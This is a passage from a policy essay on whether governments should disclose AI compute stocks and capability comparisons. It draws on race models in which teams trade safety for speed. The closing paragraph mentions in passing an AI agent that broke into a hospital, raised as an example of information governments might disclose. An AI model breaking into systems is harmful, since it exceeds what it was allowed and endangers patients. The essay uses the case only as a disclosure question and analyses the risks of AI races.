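A state that reports a total only as a range still reveals the approximate figure when it moves to a new range. If a national compute stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it passes through a range of 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents in about nine months. When the government then reports the next range, everybody learns that the total has just reached 4 million. Waiting a few months before announcing the change, and varying the wait, would make it harder to tell when this happened.

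Totals are safest to disclose when they cover many items, so publishing a count of approved weapons would suit a large military better than a small one.

Rivals would also have to believe the figures. A range is even easier to fake than an exact number, because fewer outside facts can contradict it. A rival could check a compute range against satellite images and trade records, but it has no similar check on a count of approved weapons or a summary of an internal model. Those two disclosures would therefore mostly be useful to allies and to governments that already partly trust each other, unless a confidential body had seen the underlying details.

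### Does knowing more make rivals safer?

In a 2012 Carnegie Endowment article on nuclear transparency, Acton warned against assuming that openness reduces danger, as proposals for disclosure often do. He complained that advocates of transparency treated its benefits as a truism and would not consider whether it might sometimes weaken deterrence. Carnegie and Carson similarly argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can undermine the rules it is meant to support, because it shows other states how common cheating is and makes the cheats look more threatening. They argue that governments which understand this publicise violations selectively.

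Two models of technology races deal with the question more directly. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman present the simpler one in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has an ability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

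With two teams, and with s never above 1, the winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's ability, even their own, s = μ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own ability, s = x / (1 + e).
- If everybody knows both abilities, s = d / e, where d is the leader's lead.

Working through these formulas for three invented races gives the following chances of disaster.

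| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own ability | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability matters little, rivals are bitter enemies (μ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Ability matters little, rivals are less hostile (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Ability matters a lot, rivals are bitter enemies (μ = 4, e = 1) | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the more teams know about their own and each other's abilities, the greater the danger. In these examples, complete ignorance is always the safest state, but governments cannot return to ignorance of their own programmes. Their choice is closer to the one between the last two columns, where disclosure can raise or lower the danger. It lowers the danger when rivals are less hostile, because a team that knows it is behind has less reason to hurry the leader. When ability matters a lot, disclosure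 is more dangerous, because a capable team that knows only its own strength usually feels safe enough to be careful, but cuts corners if it discovers a rival just behind.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model a race in which better performance improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning a rival's ability gives teams less reason to take risks if they turn out to be far apart, but makes them race harder and neglect safety if they turn out to be level. The second effect grows as the race becomes more decisive.

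On this account, an exact comparison of American and Chinese capabilities would be most dangerous if the two countries were nearly level and both thought that the first to build a much stronger AI would keep its lead permanently. Officials could interpret CAISI's May estimate of an eight-month American lead in different ways. If they think eight months is decisive, those in Washington may relax and those in Beijing may panic. But the estimate gives them little reason to cut safety tests if they expect several countries to share the benefits of AI, as with most technologies.

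Neither model is enough to determine what governments should disclose. Both assume that players treat the information as true, which rivals rarely do, and that they judge their chances sensibly when uncertain. A planner who always assumes the worst may already be acting as though the rival were level with him, in which case the truth could only calm him. The models include only one kind of disaster, an unsafe AI, and leave out a war that starts because one side mistakes an accident for an attack.

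The race models also concern information about ability, including compute stocks, test scores and the gap between internal and public models. Much of what governments might disclose reveals almost nothing about who is ahead, such as which military decisions they reserve for people, how they review autonomous weapons, or whether an agent that broke into a hospital was acting on orders. The race models give no reason to withhold this information. They do support caution about disclosing exact, current figures for compute stocks and capabilities, at least while the two countries are closely matched. A broad range or a year-old figure would give a nervous planner less to react to.
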